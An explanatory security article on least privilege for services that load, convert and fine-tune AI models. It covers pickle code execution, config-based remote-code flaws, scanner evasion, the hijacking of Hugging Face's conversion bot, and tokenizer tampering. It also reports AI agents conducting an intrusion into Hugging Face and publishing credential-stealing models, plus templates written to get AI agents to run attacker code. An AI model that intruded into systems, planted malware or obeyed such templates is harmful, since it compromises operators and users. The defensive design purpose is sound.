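# Least-privilege design for systems that load, convert and fine-tune AI models

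## What is least privilege, and why do model-processing systems need it?

Least privilege is the computer security principle that each program should have only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. The standard wording dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer had published a shorter list of five design principles a year earlier, based on experience with Multics, an early multi-user system, according to *Security Design Principles* (2012). The 1974 wording, which Seamons (2017) reproduces in a set of university slides, covered programs and "privileged" users, and the 1975 version extended it to all users. The US government's current definition, in the National Institute of Standards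 and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *least privilege*, expressly includes processes that act on a user's behalf.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that least privilege limits the damage that an accident or error can do. It also shortens an investigation, since fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. They did not treat it, or the seven other principles in their paper, as absolute. They thought that a design that violates one should be reviewed, and that the review may show the violation does not matter.

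Model processing means loading, converting, compressing or fine-tuning an AI model, and preparing the data for it. Systems that do this routinely open files from untrusted sources, and some of those files can run code. They also hold keys to storage and publishing accounts, because they have to fetch private inputs and upload finished models. If a malicious file runs code on such a system, that code can use the keys. What an attacker can do with them depends on how someone configured the system beforehand, often by accepting defaults.

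### One model, from download to publication

Suppose a user gives a service the address of a model on Hugging Face, the main public host for open models and datasets, and asks for a smaller version, tuned on the user's own documents and published under the user's name. The service turns the request into a series of jobs. A job is one run of a processing task on one set of inputs, and the process or machine that carries it out is the worker. Workers usually run in containers, bundles of software that each have a private view of files and processes. Many containers run on one machine, called a node, and many nodes make up a cluster. Containers on a node normally share the core of its operating system, so jobs from unrelated customers may run on the same machine with only weak isolation between them.

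The worker first downloads the model, which requires access to only one website. Traffic that leaves a job's environment is called egress, and a worker with no network rules can send it anywhere on the internet. If the model is private, the worker also needs a token, a string of characters that the website accepts as proof of identity from anyone who presents it. Tokens often grant more access than the job needs. A token that a user created to read one private model may give access to every private model in the account.

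The files then go into storage. Hadad (2026), in *Pickle in the Middle*, traces the route on Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and serving models. The developer's upload tool copies the model to a bucket, a named store of files in the cloud, and a model registry keeps a reference to that copy. Later, a Google-managed account loads the copy into the container that serves the model. Each stage has its own permissions, and a file tampered with at one stage runs with the permissions of the next.

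Conversion means reading the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and writing them out in another format or at lower precision. The worker needs access only to one input and a place to write one output. Conversion also requires it to open the stranger's file, and some formats let the file's author run code on the machine that opens it. That code can do whatever the worker can do. On a rented cloud machine, this usually includes using a role, a named set of permissions that the cloud provider attaches to the job so that nobody has to store a password in it. Programs inside the worker get the role's credentials from the metadata service, an address inside the machine that provides them, and a hostile program can get them too unless something blocks its access.

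Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, here the user's documents. Fine-tuning jobs tend to get broad permissions because they have to read a customer's data, and the platform's designers cannot know in advance where the customer keeps it. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested these permissions on Google's Vertex AI in *ModeLeak* (2024). A user with only the permission to create custom training jobs could run code under an account that Google attached to the job by default. That account could create storage buckets, read, write or delete any bucket in the customer's project, and access every table in the project's data warehouse. Google has fixed those specific flaws, but in March 2026 Unit 42 again found excessive default permissions, this time on the account behind AI agents on the same platform.

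Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* (2025) documented a similar weakness in SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service. Its quick setup created a role that could read and write every storage bucket in the customer's account. In a demonstration, an imported model used this role to alter scripts belonging to Glue, a separate data-processing service, so that the attacker's code would run there too. Security engineers call this spread from one compromised system to others "lateral movement."

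AWS, Amazon's cloud division, narrowed the default role after the report, but it is still some way from least privilege. The standard policy in AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*, which the guide calls "fairly broad", lets a job read, write and delete files in any bucket with "sagemaker" or "aws-glue" in its name. The buckets in Aqua Security's demonstration had such names. The guide also shows how to limit those rights to two named buckets, but operators must write that narrower role themselves.

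A worker may also be able to reach files that belong to other customers. *SAPwned* (2024) describes how researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz signed up as ordinary customers of SAP AI Core, a service for training and running AI models, and submitted a normal job. They didn't need a flaw to run their own code, because a training service is meant to run customers' code. Network rules stopped them from exploring SAP's internal systems until they found a setting that exempted their job from the rules. They could then open six file stores without a password. These held AI data, including customers' code and training datasets, in folders sorted by customer number. Another internal service, also without a password, let them become administrators of the whole cluster and read customers' cloud keys in plain text. SAP had fixed all of these problems by May 2024, and the research compromised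 no customer data.

Publishing requires write permission, ideally to only one repository. A publishing token may well be the most valuable credential a worker holds, because anyone who has it can replace files that other people download and trust. Wiz's researchers also gained access to credentials of this kind, which would have let them alter the images (packaged software) from which SAP's service starts its containers. A break-in through one customer's job could then have spread to jobs that had not yet started.

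### File checks and their limits

Many defences against hostile models check the model file to try to stop hostile code from running. For example, a scanner looks for suspicious instructions, or a loading option refuses scripts that came with the model. Operators who apply least privilege assume that some hostile code will eventually run, and they limit the harm it can do. A sensible operator uses both approaches, because file checks can fail without anybody noticing.

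In Aqua Security's demonstration, for example, the user had turned off the setting for remote code, but SageMaker's serving software ran the model's script anyway because the setting governs only Hugging Face's own loading library. In the attack that Hadad found, the developer's original file was harmless, so a scan on the developer's machine would have found nothing wrong. Google's upload tool used a predictable bucket name and didn't check who owned the bucket. An outsider could therefore create the bucket first, then replace the developer's model with a malicious one in the short interval before Google's account read it. The malicious code would run when the model was loaded, before any validation. Google completed its fix in April 2026.

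In both cases, the damage depended on what the loading process could access. If the process had been given a narrow role, the hostile code would still have run, but it could have stolen little.

Default permissions are broad mostly because narrow ones are inconvenient. Aqua Security found many open-source projects that grant access to all of an account's storage, often to avoid breaking features or to spare users from selecting buckets by hand. When a job's role lacks a permission it needs, the job stops with an access error, and someone has to work out which permission is missing.

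Saltzer and Schroeder considered it an advantage that a system which refuses access unless a rule permits it tends to fail by refusing, because people notice refusals quickly. When a system permits access by default, a failure tends to let something through and may go unnoticed for a long time. The argument is fifty years old and still holds, though it is harder to accept when a training run is due soon.

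### Who the attacker may be

The most obvious attacker is someone who uploads a hostile file. They need an account on a public site and a plausible model or dataset, and then they have to wait for someone to process it.

A worker relies on many software packages that other people wrote. Anyone who controls one of them, whether as its legitimate maintainer or by taking over the maintainer's account, can run code in every job that installs it. Inspecting the model does not reveal this kind of attack, because the attacker has not altered the model.

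Someone with a stolen credential may not need to break into a job, and working credentials are easy to find. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports a search of all 187 million files in Hugging Face's public datasets, which found 221,303 live credentials in 6,003 datasets. With some of them, a thief could compromise a dependency by pushing code into software that millions of people install.

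Any of these attackers may be a person or an autonomous agent, meaning an AI system that plans and acts without a human at each step. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own models carried out the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. An agent can do no more with a role than the role permits, but it can try every permission much faster than a person would. It is therefore unwise to leave unneeded access in place on the assumption that nobody will try it.

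### Blast radius and the five controls

A component's blast radius is everything an intruder can reach after compromising it. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) writes that modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, are designed on the assumption that somebody will eventually break them, so their builders add further defences to limit the blast radius.

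The blast radius of a conversion worker with SageMaker's old default role included every bucket in the account. A role that covers only one input and one output location limits the blast radius in storage to those two locations. Least privilege still can't stop hostile code in the worker from corrupting the converted model, because the worker has to be able to write that model.

Five controls limit the damage an intruder can do, and each limits something different. Credentials limit which actions the intruder is permitted to take. A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits, so an intruder who steals a token that can only read one model gains little.

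Network rules limit where data can go. Their strictest common form is default deny, which blocks every connection the operator has not allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder called this goal confinement, meaning that a borrowed program can use data but cannot release it. A stranger's model that runs code when it loads is a borrowed program in this sense.

The sandbox bounds what the code can touch on the machine itself: its files, its devices, the operating system and the neighbouring jobs.

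Operators can limit how long an intruder keeps access by creating a new environment for each job and destroying it afterwards, along with anything the intruder installed there. Destroying the environment does not cancel a token that the intruder has already copied out, which is one reason to make credentials expire quickly.

The controls have to back each other up. In Wiz's test, the network rules were the main obstacle, and once they failed, the researchers moved through internal services that trusted anyone who could connect. Wiz concluded that better protection on those services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. In *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*, Borah (2026) argues more generally for pairing scoped, short-lived credentials with strict egress limits, so that one compromised component does not lead to a full breach.

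The remaining control, correlation, limits how long an intruder goes unnoticed by joining events from different logs or jobs to reveal one pattern of activity. Borah explains that installing a package, looking up a credential and sending a request to an outside address each look ordinary alone, and only the sequence reveals the breach. When jobs last minutes, that sequence may run across dozens of them, so no single worker's log contains it. Each worker also has to send its records elsewhere as the job runs, because they are lost when the worker is discarded. A clever attacker can also erase them, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that a system could rely on recording break-ins instead of preventing them.

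## How can a model or dataset file run code on the machine that opens it?

A model file can run code because some formats store instructions for rebuilding the model alongside its numbers. The software that opens the file carries out those instructions, which in the most common of these formats can call almost any function on the machine. Safer formats leave the instructions out, but a model usually comes as a folder, and several of the other files in it can also cause code to run.

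### Pickle

Pickle is Python's built-in module for saving objects to a file and rebuilding them later. Most machine-learning software uses Python, so pickle became a common way to save models. PyTorch, the main library for building models, has traditionally used pickle in the files it saves.

A pickle is a small program. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example in which a library represents a model's weights as an object called a tensor and keeps the numbers in a separate file. Python saves the tensor as instructions for rebuilding it, which name a function that reads weights and the file to read. Python loads the pickle in four steps.

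1. Python looks up the function by its name and imports it.
2. Python reads the filename from the pickle.
3. Python calls the function with that filename, and the function returns a tensor.
4. The instructions end, and Python hands the tensor to the program that asked for it.

A pickle file's author chooses which functions Python calls while loading the file, and Python doesn't check whether they have anything to do with models. An attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands, and it will run before the program has received any model to inspect. Researchers have found malicious pickles on Hugging Face that collected details of the machine, stole credentials or gave the attacker remote control.

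People have warned about the danger of pickles since at least 2011, but they are still common. Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face repositories, the public folders that hold a model's files, with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, about 45% of them contained a pickle and about 21% offered the model only as a pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Authors who convert a model to a safer format often keep the old pickle beside it. Some people who fine-tune a model from a safe file publish the result with a new pickle that records their training settings.

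### Code that comes with the model

Some models need code that the loading library doesn't include, often because their design is new. Their authors put Python files in the repository, and the model's configuration file specifies which ones to use. Hugging Face's main loading libraries are Transformers, mostly for language models, and Diffusers, for models that generate images, video and audio. Both are supposed to run a repository's code only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting, which is off by default. Turning it on lets the repository's author run any code on the user's machine, so a service that processes strangers' models should leave it off.

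Attackers use this route. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that on November 24, 2026 an AI agent published a model whose configuration file pointed to Python code that stole credentials. The code ran for anyone who loaded the model with the setting on. Five hours later the same account published a malicious model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and the researchers who found them saw no sign of a real victim.

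Some malicious repositories rely on the user, rather than the loading software, to run their code. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI release with instructions for users to run a script themselves. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads, though that number was almost certainly inflated. An automated worker would not have followed the instructions unless it was an AI agent that reads them.

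### The 2026 flaws in Hugging Face's libraries

In 2026, the security company Pluto Security found that a configuration file could make Transformers run a stranger's code even with the setting off. Transformers copied every entry in the file into its own settings, including an internal setting that selects the code for part of the model's calculations. If that setting's entry looked like the address of a Hugging Face repository, the library downloaded the code there and ran it without prompting the user.

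The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines that also had an optional package called kernels. Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0 in March 2026, and Pluto Security disclosed it in June. Nearly three months after the fix, about 23% of weekly installs were still of vulnerable versions. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of those versions before the fix but only 1.7 million of the kernels package, so probably far fewer machines were at risk than the first figure suggests. However, GPU servers dedicated to running models are the most likely to have the package installed.

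Another flaw, in Transformers 5.2.0, let the configuration file of one type of model set the value of trust_remote_code even when the user had refused to allow remote code, according to *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. SGLang, a separate program that serves models, had a similar flaw. If a tokenizer (the component that splits text into units for the model) loaded in an unexpected form, SGLang could silently try again with remote code turned on, according to Positive Technologies' *Sgl · Sglang · CVE-2026-7669*.

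*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traces a group of flaws in Diffusers to one design mistake. The library checked for custom code while downloading a repository, then decided in a separate step which code to load. Code that the check missed but the loading step accepted would run without consent. An attacker could get code past the check by using a file with an unexpected name, or by changing the repository between the library's two download requests. In local tests, the gap between those requests lasted about 0.3 seconds, so the second attack would work only occasionally, and only with a repository that many people download.

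Diffusers skipped its check for models loaded from a local folder. This would have exposed some careful operators, because a service that downloads models in one job and opens them in another always loads from a local folder. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in Diffusers 0.38.0, released in April 2026, by moving the check to the point where the library loads code.

Zaban and Shani found a related problem in Transformers for users who do allow remote code. After a user had reviewed and approved a repository's code, the library could fetch a newer version, print a warning and run that version. Operators can prevent this by pinning the code, which means requesting one exact version of the repository by its identifier.

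Downloaded code may also run later, even if the user refused permission to run it. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes this risk in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026). Versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 of the library could save a Python file from the repository to disk before asking the user for permission. The library still refused to run the file without consent, but the file stayed on disk after the user said no, and a later job using the same disk cache might run it. CERT/CC knew of no patch when it published the note on September 1.

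Flaws in conversion tools can also let a model run code. The Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a conversion script, for one type of speech model, that inserted text from the model into Python code and ran the result without proper checks. The attack worked only if someone converted the malicious model, but conversion services convert models routinely.

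### Templates, tokenizers and datasets

Many language models come with a chat template, a short program that arranges a conversation into the layout the model expects. Software that runs a template should confine it so that it can only rearrange text. SGLang did not do this, so a malicious template in a model file could run code on an SGLang server (CERT/CC, 2026). The code ran only when the server received a particular type of request after loading the model (The Hacker News, 2026). The security company JFrog describes an earlier flaw in old versions of the llama-cpp-python library, where loading the model was enough to run the code. A conversion job that never uses the template would probably have been safe from the SGLang flaw but not the llama-cpp-python one.

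Both flaws involved GGUF, a format designed to load and run models quickly. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a November 2026 scan of Hugging Face's 3.27 million public model repositories, about 226,000 of which held GGUF files, found five malicious models. Two hid a Windows program after the end of the model's data, which loading software does not read. The models' templates were written to get a person, or an AI agent with command-line access, to run the attacker's code, so loading the models did no harm by itself.

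Tampering with a tokenizer file can change a model's output without running hostile code on the machine that loads the file. The file lists the pieces of text that a model can produce, and the AI-security company HiddenLayer showed that replacing an entry changes the output wherever the model uses that piece. This can alter the instructions that a model sends to other software, such as the address of a website to open. ControlPlane, a security consultancy, notes that the tampering survives fine-tuning and that no public scanner could detect it at the time.

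Datasets need the same caution as models, because the software that prepares them also interprets files from strangers. Zaban and Shani mention that in July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's workers.

### Scanners and restricted loaders

A scanner searches a pickle for signs of an attack, usually by comparing the functions it names with a list of dangerous ones. Most scanners read the file without running it, but some load it in isolation and monitor what it does. A restricted loader opens the pickle but calls only functions on a permitted list. PyTorch has included a restricted loader since 2022 and has used it by default since version 2.6.

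If an attacker uses a dangerous function that nobody else has thought of, a scanner will probably miss it, but a restricted loader will block it. However, a restricted loader also blocks harmless models that use unusual functions.

Kellas and colleagues tried to reduce that drawback with a loader called PickleBall. It analyses the source code of the library that produced a model to work out which functions a model of that type needs, then permits only those functions during loading. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library, and the restrictions added a median of under 2% to loading time.

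PickleBall and three existing tools were tested on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. In *ShadowPickle* (2026), Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun ran a tougher test. They altered each of 1,000 popular models in three ways to make 3,000 malicious ones designed to evade detection, then tested five tools on these and 3,000 harmless models.

| Tool | Type | PickleBall test: harmless models accepted (of 252) | PickleBall test: malicious models caught (of 84) | ShadowPickle test: harmless models accepted (of 3,000) | ShadowPickle test: malicious models caught (of 3,000) |
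|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 236 | 75 | 3,000 | 0 |
| PickleScan | Scanner | not tested | not tested | 3,000 | 0 |
| Fickling | Scanner with a list of permitted functions | not tested | not tested | 166 | 3,000 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner that watches the model load | 252 | 44 | 3,000 | 2,681 |
| PyTorch's safe loader | Restricted loader | 157 | 84 | 2,946 | 2,039 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 201 | 84 | not tested | not tested |

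ModelScan did well in the PickleBall test but caught nothing in the ShadowPickle test. (The PickleBall paper reports no false alarms for ModelScan in its text but lists 16 in its results table.) Five of the nine malicious models that ModelScan missed in the PickleBall test used functions that weren't on its list. Even so, the PickleBall result probably overstates how well scanners detect malicious models, because 82 of the 84 in the collection were included only because a scanner had already found them on Hugging Face.

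In the ShadowPickle test, the tools missed 48.5% of the 15,000 checks of malicious models, and 63% of those for the hardest of the three variants. These averages are of little use to an operator because the tools differ so widely. Fickling caught every malicious model but also flagged 94% of the harmless ones, so operators are likely to ignore its alarms. ModelTracer did best overall, catching 89% with no false alarms, but it missed almost half of the malicious models in the PickleBall test. It also has to load each model to examine it, so it needs its own sandbox.

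Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded five of their models to Hugging Face, where several commercial and open-source scanners check new files. The hardest variant passed all of them. These models show what a skilled attacker could do, but not how often anyone does it.

PyTorch's safe loader stopped every malicious model in the PickleBall test but also refused 95 harmless ones, all from four libraries. Kellas and colleagues also found that 219 (15%) of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles contained at least one model the safe loader could not open. In the ShadowPickle test, the safe loader refused only about 2% of harmless models. An operator can't predict from these figures what share of harmless models the loader will refuse, and should measure it on the models that customers submit.

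Refusals also lead people to turn off safe loading. The developers of flair, a language-processing library, disabled PyTorch's safe loader in their code because it would not load their models. A flair user could therefore have the latest version of PyTorch, which uses the safe loader by default, and still open pickles without restriction. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models in the test, but only 19 of the 63 YOLO image-recognition models.

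Restricted loaders can fail against attackers too. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that had defeated a list of permitted functions. A year later, PyTorch's safe loader stopped every ShadowPickle model of two variants but only 39 of the 1,000 models of the third. A list of permitted functions also gives no protection against a bug in the loader itself. Cherny (2026) reports in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* that a malicious model file could corrupt PyTorch's memory despite the safe loader.

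### Formats that hold only numbers

The third defence is to refuse pickles and accept only formats that cannot contain instructions. The best known is safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022. A safetensors file holds a model's weights and a small block of descriptive text. The software that opens it copies numbers into memory and cannot call a function named in the file.

There is a strong case for relying on safetensors. Its files contain no instructions to run, whereas scanners and restricted loaders have to distinguish good instructions from bad ones and sometimes get it wrong. Independent auditors have examined the format. Major developers use it, including for Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, so a service that accepts only safetensors can still process many of the models that customers want. Kellas and colleagues found that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face used pickle,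 so an operator who refused pickle files would have avoided nearly all of them, with no false alarms and no lists to maintain.

All of this applies to the weights file. The configuration flaw that Pluto Security found was in a different file, so it worked just as well on a model with safetensors weights. The flaws that let a repository's Python code run without consent didn't depend on the weights' format either. Tokenizer tampering also affects safetensors models, but it corrupts their output rather than running code.

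In January 2026, Unit 42 found flaws in three libraries, one from NVIDIA, one from Salesforce, and one from Apple and a Swiss university. All three used Hydra, a tool that builds parts of a model from a description in its configuration. The description was supposed to name a component of the library, but Hydra would accept the name of any function and call it. Pickle has the same weakness. The safetensors format was designed to avoid it, yet the Salesforce and Apple libraries were vulnerable even though they load only safetensors files. In the Apple library, the hostile description could even be in the metadata of the safetensors file itself.

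The developers have fixed all three libraries, and as of December 2025 Unit 42 had found no attacks that used the flaws. NVIDIA's fix looks up each named item and checks what it really is before calling it. Hydra's developers added a list of forbidden names, but it is easy to get around because the same function can have several names. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face rely on, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. Not all of those are vulnerable, but few operators will have checked which ones are.

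A service that converts models from pickle to safetensors usually has to open the pickle first. Researchers showed in 2024 that a malicious pickle could hijack the bot that did this conversion on Hugging Face.

### Should a designer assume that code will run?

In the winter of 2025–26, a single line in a configuration file could run an attacker's code on the worker of a service that accepted models from strangers, if the service had both Transformers and the kernels package installed. This was possible even if the operator accepted only safetensors, left remote code off and used the current version of Transformers. The flaw was in every Transformers release for about six months, and during that time operators had no patch or public warning.

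Successful attacks of this kind seem to be rare. Researchers found most of the 2026 flaws, and the November scan found five malicious GGUF repositories among some 226,000. A company that loads only its own models, or a few that its staff have reviewed and pinned, may sensibly decide that an elaborate sandbox isn't worth the trouble. A public conversion service is more exposed because an attacker can choose which files to send and keep trying until the service opens one that lets them in.

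An operator who refuses pickles where possible, uses the restricted loader for the rest, pins versions and updates libraries promptly will still stop most of the attacks described here, with little effort. A scanner also helps if the operator stops when it raises an alarm and doesn't assume a file is safe because the scanner found nothing.

A sandbox won't protect against an altered tokenizer, because the worker runs as intended and still produces a corrupted model. If a model is described as derived from a well-known one, the operator can compare its tokenizer file and chat template with the originals and ask the customer about any differences.

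## How can a conversion job be split so that the untrusted step holds no credentials?

An operator can use three separate programs to download the model, convert it and publish the result. Only the converter opens the untrusted file, and it has no credentials or network access. Hugging Face's conversion service ran all three steps in one process, and in 2024 the security company HiddenLayer took control of that process with a malicious model.

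### The conversion bot

The service is meant to move users from pickle to safetensors. A user enters a repository's name, and the service downloads the PyTorch weights, converts them and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or reject. The pull request comes from an official account called SFconvertbot. Anyone can request a conversion of any public repository, including one owned by someone else.

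HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* starts from the conversion service's public code, which loaded pickle files without restriction. The researchers ran a copy of the service and gave it a model containing a harmless command. The command ran, but the conversion then failed a check because the old and new files differed in size by more than 1%. The size check ran after the model's code and in the same process, so the researchers had the model replace the check with a function that never raised an error. The live service also converted the altered model and opened a pull request as usual.

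The researchers also made the model send a web request from the live service to their own server, and the request arrived. Hostile code could therefore run on the service and send data to the internet.

Their other two findings are inferences, though good ones. The researchers saw from the code that the bot's token was in an environment variable, which any code in the process can read, but they did not take the token. They also tested whether hostile code could survive from one job to the next, but only on a look-alike service they had built. They replaced a function there with an attacker's version, which was still in place after they reloaded the page. If the real service behaved the same way, one malicious model could have altered every model converted after it and stolen the tokens of users who were converting private models.

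The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, though its Hugging Face profile has also shown 51,307, apparently for the same count. Google and Microsoft had both accepted some of its changes. HiddenLayer found that, among each company's ten most downloaded models, those with a change from the bot had 16.3 million downloads in a single month. These figures show how far an attack could have spread, but HiddenLayer reported no actual abuse.

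A pull request from the conversion bot can take effect before anyone accepts it. SemanticDiff's *Make using safetensors files automated* reproduces a change to the Transformers library that applies when a user requests safetensors weights and the repository has none. The library finds an open conversion pull request, or requests one from the conversion service, and loads the model from it. For public models, it also checks that the bot's account opened the pull request, but anyone with the bot's token could pass that check.

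### The service in 2026

The service was still running in March 2026, using a script that Hugging Face had changed about two months earlier. The script now opens pickles with PyTorch's restricted loader, as a copy from June 2024 already did. This loader should stop the model that HiddenLayer used.

The same process still downloads the model, converts it, checks the result and opens the pull request with the bot's token. The token's safety therefore depends heavily on the loader. The ShadowPickle tests and the PyTorch memory flaw showed that restricted loaders can fail. If a similar attack worked on the service's version of PyTorch, hostile code would again run in the same process as the token. The script does not show whether Hugging Face has since restricted the service's network access or the token's scope.

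Besides checking file size, the script reads the new file back after saving it and confirms that every tensor equals the one it loaded from the pickle. This catches mistakes in saving, but hostile code could change the tensors before the comparison or replace the comparison itself, as HiddenLayer did with the size check.

People can also run the script on their own machines, where it warns that opening a pickle is unsafe and suggests the hosted service for untrusted files. That advice is sensible for the user, but it sends the most suspicious files to a process that can propose changes to any public repository.

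### Fetch, convert, publish

Splitting the script would take little rewriting. The function that converts a file needs only an input path, an output path and a list of duplicate tensors to leave out. It doesn't use the token or the network, so the steps that use either one can move into other programs.

A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has about 14 GB of weights. Suppose its author has published them as two pickle files, with an index that lists which file holds each tensor.

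The fetcher downloads these files without interpreting them. It can reach only Hugging Face and, if the model is private, holds a token that can read only that repository. It first looks up the current version's commit ID, an identifier that always refers to the same contents, and uses that ID for every download. It downloads the weights, the index and the configuration, but no Python files. It stops if the download exceeds a limit, such as 20 GB. Finally, it records a hash of each file, a short value that changes if the contents change, and exits.

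Without a commit ID, the fetcher could download a mixture of versions. A branch name such as "main" refers to the newest version, and an owner can move a version tag to different files. When a model comes in parts, the Hugging Face script fetches the requested version of the index but doesn't specify a version for the parts, so it gets the latest ones. These parts may not match the index if the owner, or an intruder in the owner's account, has changed the repository.

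Few developers pin the version of a model their code loads. Hinds and Kammel, in *Silent Injection*, searched the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668 that used Transformers. They rated 1,618 of these unsafe, 48 partially safe and only two safe. The ratings reflect whether projects took this precaution, not whether they were attacked, and pinning doesn't make a malicious model safe. A conversion service can pin versions more easily than most of these projects could, because it can take the newest version when a job starts and use it until the job ends, instead of choosing one months in advance and keeping it up to date.

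The converter starts after the fetcher has exited and runs in its own sandbox. It has read-only access to the input folder and can write to one empty output folder with a size limit. It has no token, no network access and no route to the metadata service, so the operator has to install its software beforehand and supply the configuration file, which Hugging Face's current script downloads during the job. Hostile code may well run in this sandbox, where it can read the model it arrived with, waste computing time and write anything to the output folder. The platform destroys the converter when it finishes or runs out of time.

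The publisher starts once the converter no longer exists, so hostile code cannot swap a file after the publisher has checked it. The publisher never opens the original weights, and its token only lets it propose changes to one repository. That repository's name has to come from the user's request. If the publisher took the name from a file in the output folder, hostile code could make it send a malicious model to somebody else's repository under the bot's name.

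Another program has to start these steps in order and hand out the credentials. It has more privileges than any of the three steps, so it should not open any of the model's files, including the configuration.

HiddenLayer's code would still have run under this design, but it would have found no token and its web request would have failed. It could not have reached the size check, which would have been in another program, and the next user would have had a new converter.

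The split protects the credentials only while untrusted code stays inside the sandbox. Code that escapes onto the node may find the fetcher's or publisher's token there if those programs share the machine. An operator can run the publisher on separate nodes, but the output must then be moved between machines. At 1 GB a second, moving 14 GB takes 14 seconds, which is tolerable for most conversion services. The larger burden is probably the engineering time needed to maintain three programs and handle jobs that stop halfway.

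### What the publisher checks

The publisher needs a description of the correct output that does not come from the converter. For well-known model designs, the operator can keep a list of expected tensors and work out their shapes from a few numbers in the configuration file. If the example model has 32 layers with nine tensors each and three tensors outside the layers, the output should contain 291 tensors. The index file also lists the tensors' names, and the publisher can read it as plain text.

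As a shortcut, an operator can have Transformers build an empty model from the configuration and list its tensors. This should be done in another sandbox without credentials, because the flaw that Pluto Security found let a configuration file run code in that library.

| Check | Expected result for the example model | What the check can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Only the expected safetensors files and their index | An added script or configuration file |
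| Tensor names | The 291 on the list, apart from known duplicates | Missing or extra tensors |
| Shapes | As calculated, for example 4,096 by 4,096 | Tensors that don't fit the model's design |
| Number type | The same 16-bit type as the original | A change of precision (32-bit numbers would double the file to 28 GB) |
| Header size | Under 1 MB | An oversized header that uses up memory or hides data |
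| Data size | Exactly the total for the listed tensors, about 14 GB | Missing or added data |
| Hash | The same when checked and when uploaded | A file that changed after the checks |

Most of these checks need only the header, a block of text at the start of a safetensors file that gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. For instance, a 4,096 by 4,096 tensor of 16-bit numbers must occupy 33,554,432 bytes, which the publisher can confirm without loading the model.

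The safetensors format requires the tensors to account for every byte of data, with no gaps, according to its documentation on docs.rs. This helps because it prevents one file from also passing as a file of another type. *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit by Trail of Bits, found the weakness that this rule addresses, which was that someone could append extra data to a safetensors file and the file would remain valid.

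GGUF does not protect against extra data after the last tensor, so two GGUF models with a hidden Windows program still loaded, as Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. A service that produces GGUF files should therefore check that each file ends where its last tensor does.

The safetensors library accepts headers of up to 100 MB, a limit that PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes as protection against files that exhaust a machine's memory. The header in the example needs only about 35 KB, for 291 entries of about 120 characters each. Hugging Face's script also sets a loose limit on total size. The new file can be up to 1% (140 MB in this case) larger than the original, which leaves room for extra tensors, and there is no minimum size.

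The check on names has to allow for duplicates, because some models use one tensor under two names. Hugging Face's script keeps one copy of such a tensor and records the other name in the header's free-text metadata. The publisher should accept only the duplicates that the model's design calls for, and refuse any other unexpected metadata. In the Apple library that Unit 42 studied, an attacker could run code through metadata of this kind.

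The pull request should list the original's commit ID, the hashes of the input and output files, and the version of the conversion software, so that anyone can repeat the conversion. The hashes do not show whether the converted weights are correct.

The publisher holds a token while it reads a header that hostile code may have written, so a bug in its header-reading code could expose the token. To reduce this risk, an operator can run the checks in a separate process that has no token and passes the approved hash to a very small uploader that does. The uploader confirms that the file matches the hash and sends it without parsing its contents.

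Strict checks will also reject some legitimate models, especially those with new or unusual designs. The operator can add each design by hand, or check only the names in the index and the total size. The second option is weaker, but the token covers only one repository, so a mistake can't spread to others.

### Altered weights

A hostile converter can still write 291 tensors with the right names, shapes and types but the wrong values. The safetensors library does not check values, and docs.rs' *Crate safetensors* notes that a file may contain infinities. The publisher can search for infinities, but it cannot tell from the file alone that an ordinary-looking number is wrong. HiddenLayer gives the example of a backdoor that lets someone get past a facial recognition system.

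Weights can also conceal data. Düzgün recounts that researchers hid malware in the low bits of a model's weights in 2021. At one bit per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model can hide 875 MB. The hidden program does nothing until other software extracts it. The converter could leak data by hiding it in the weights, but the only secret it has access to is the model itself.

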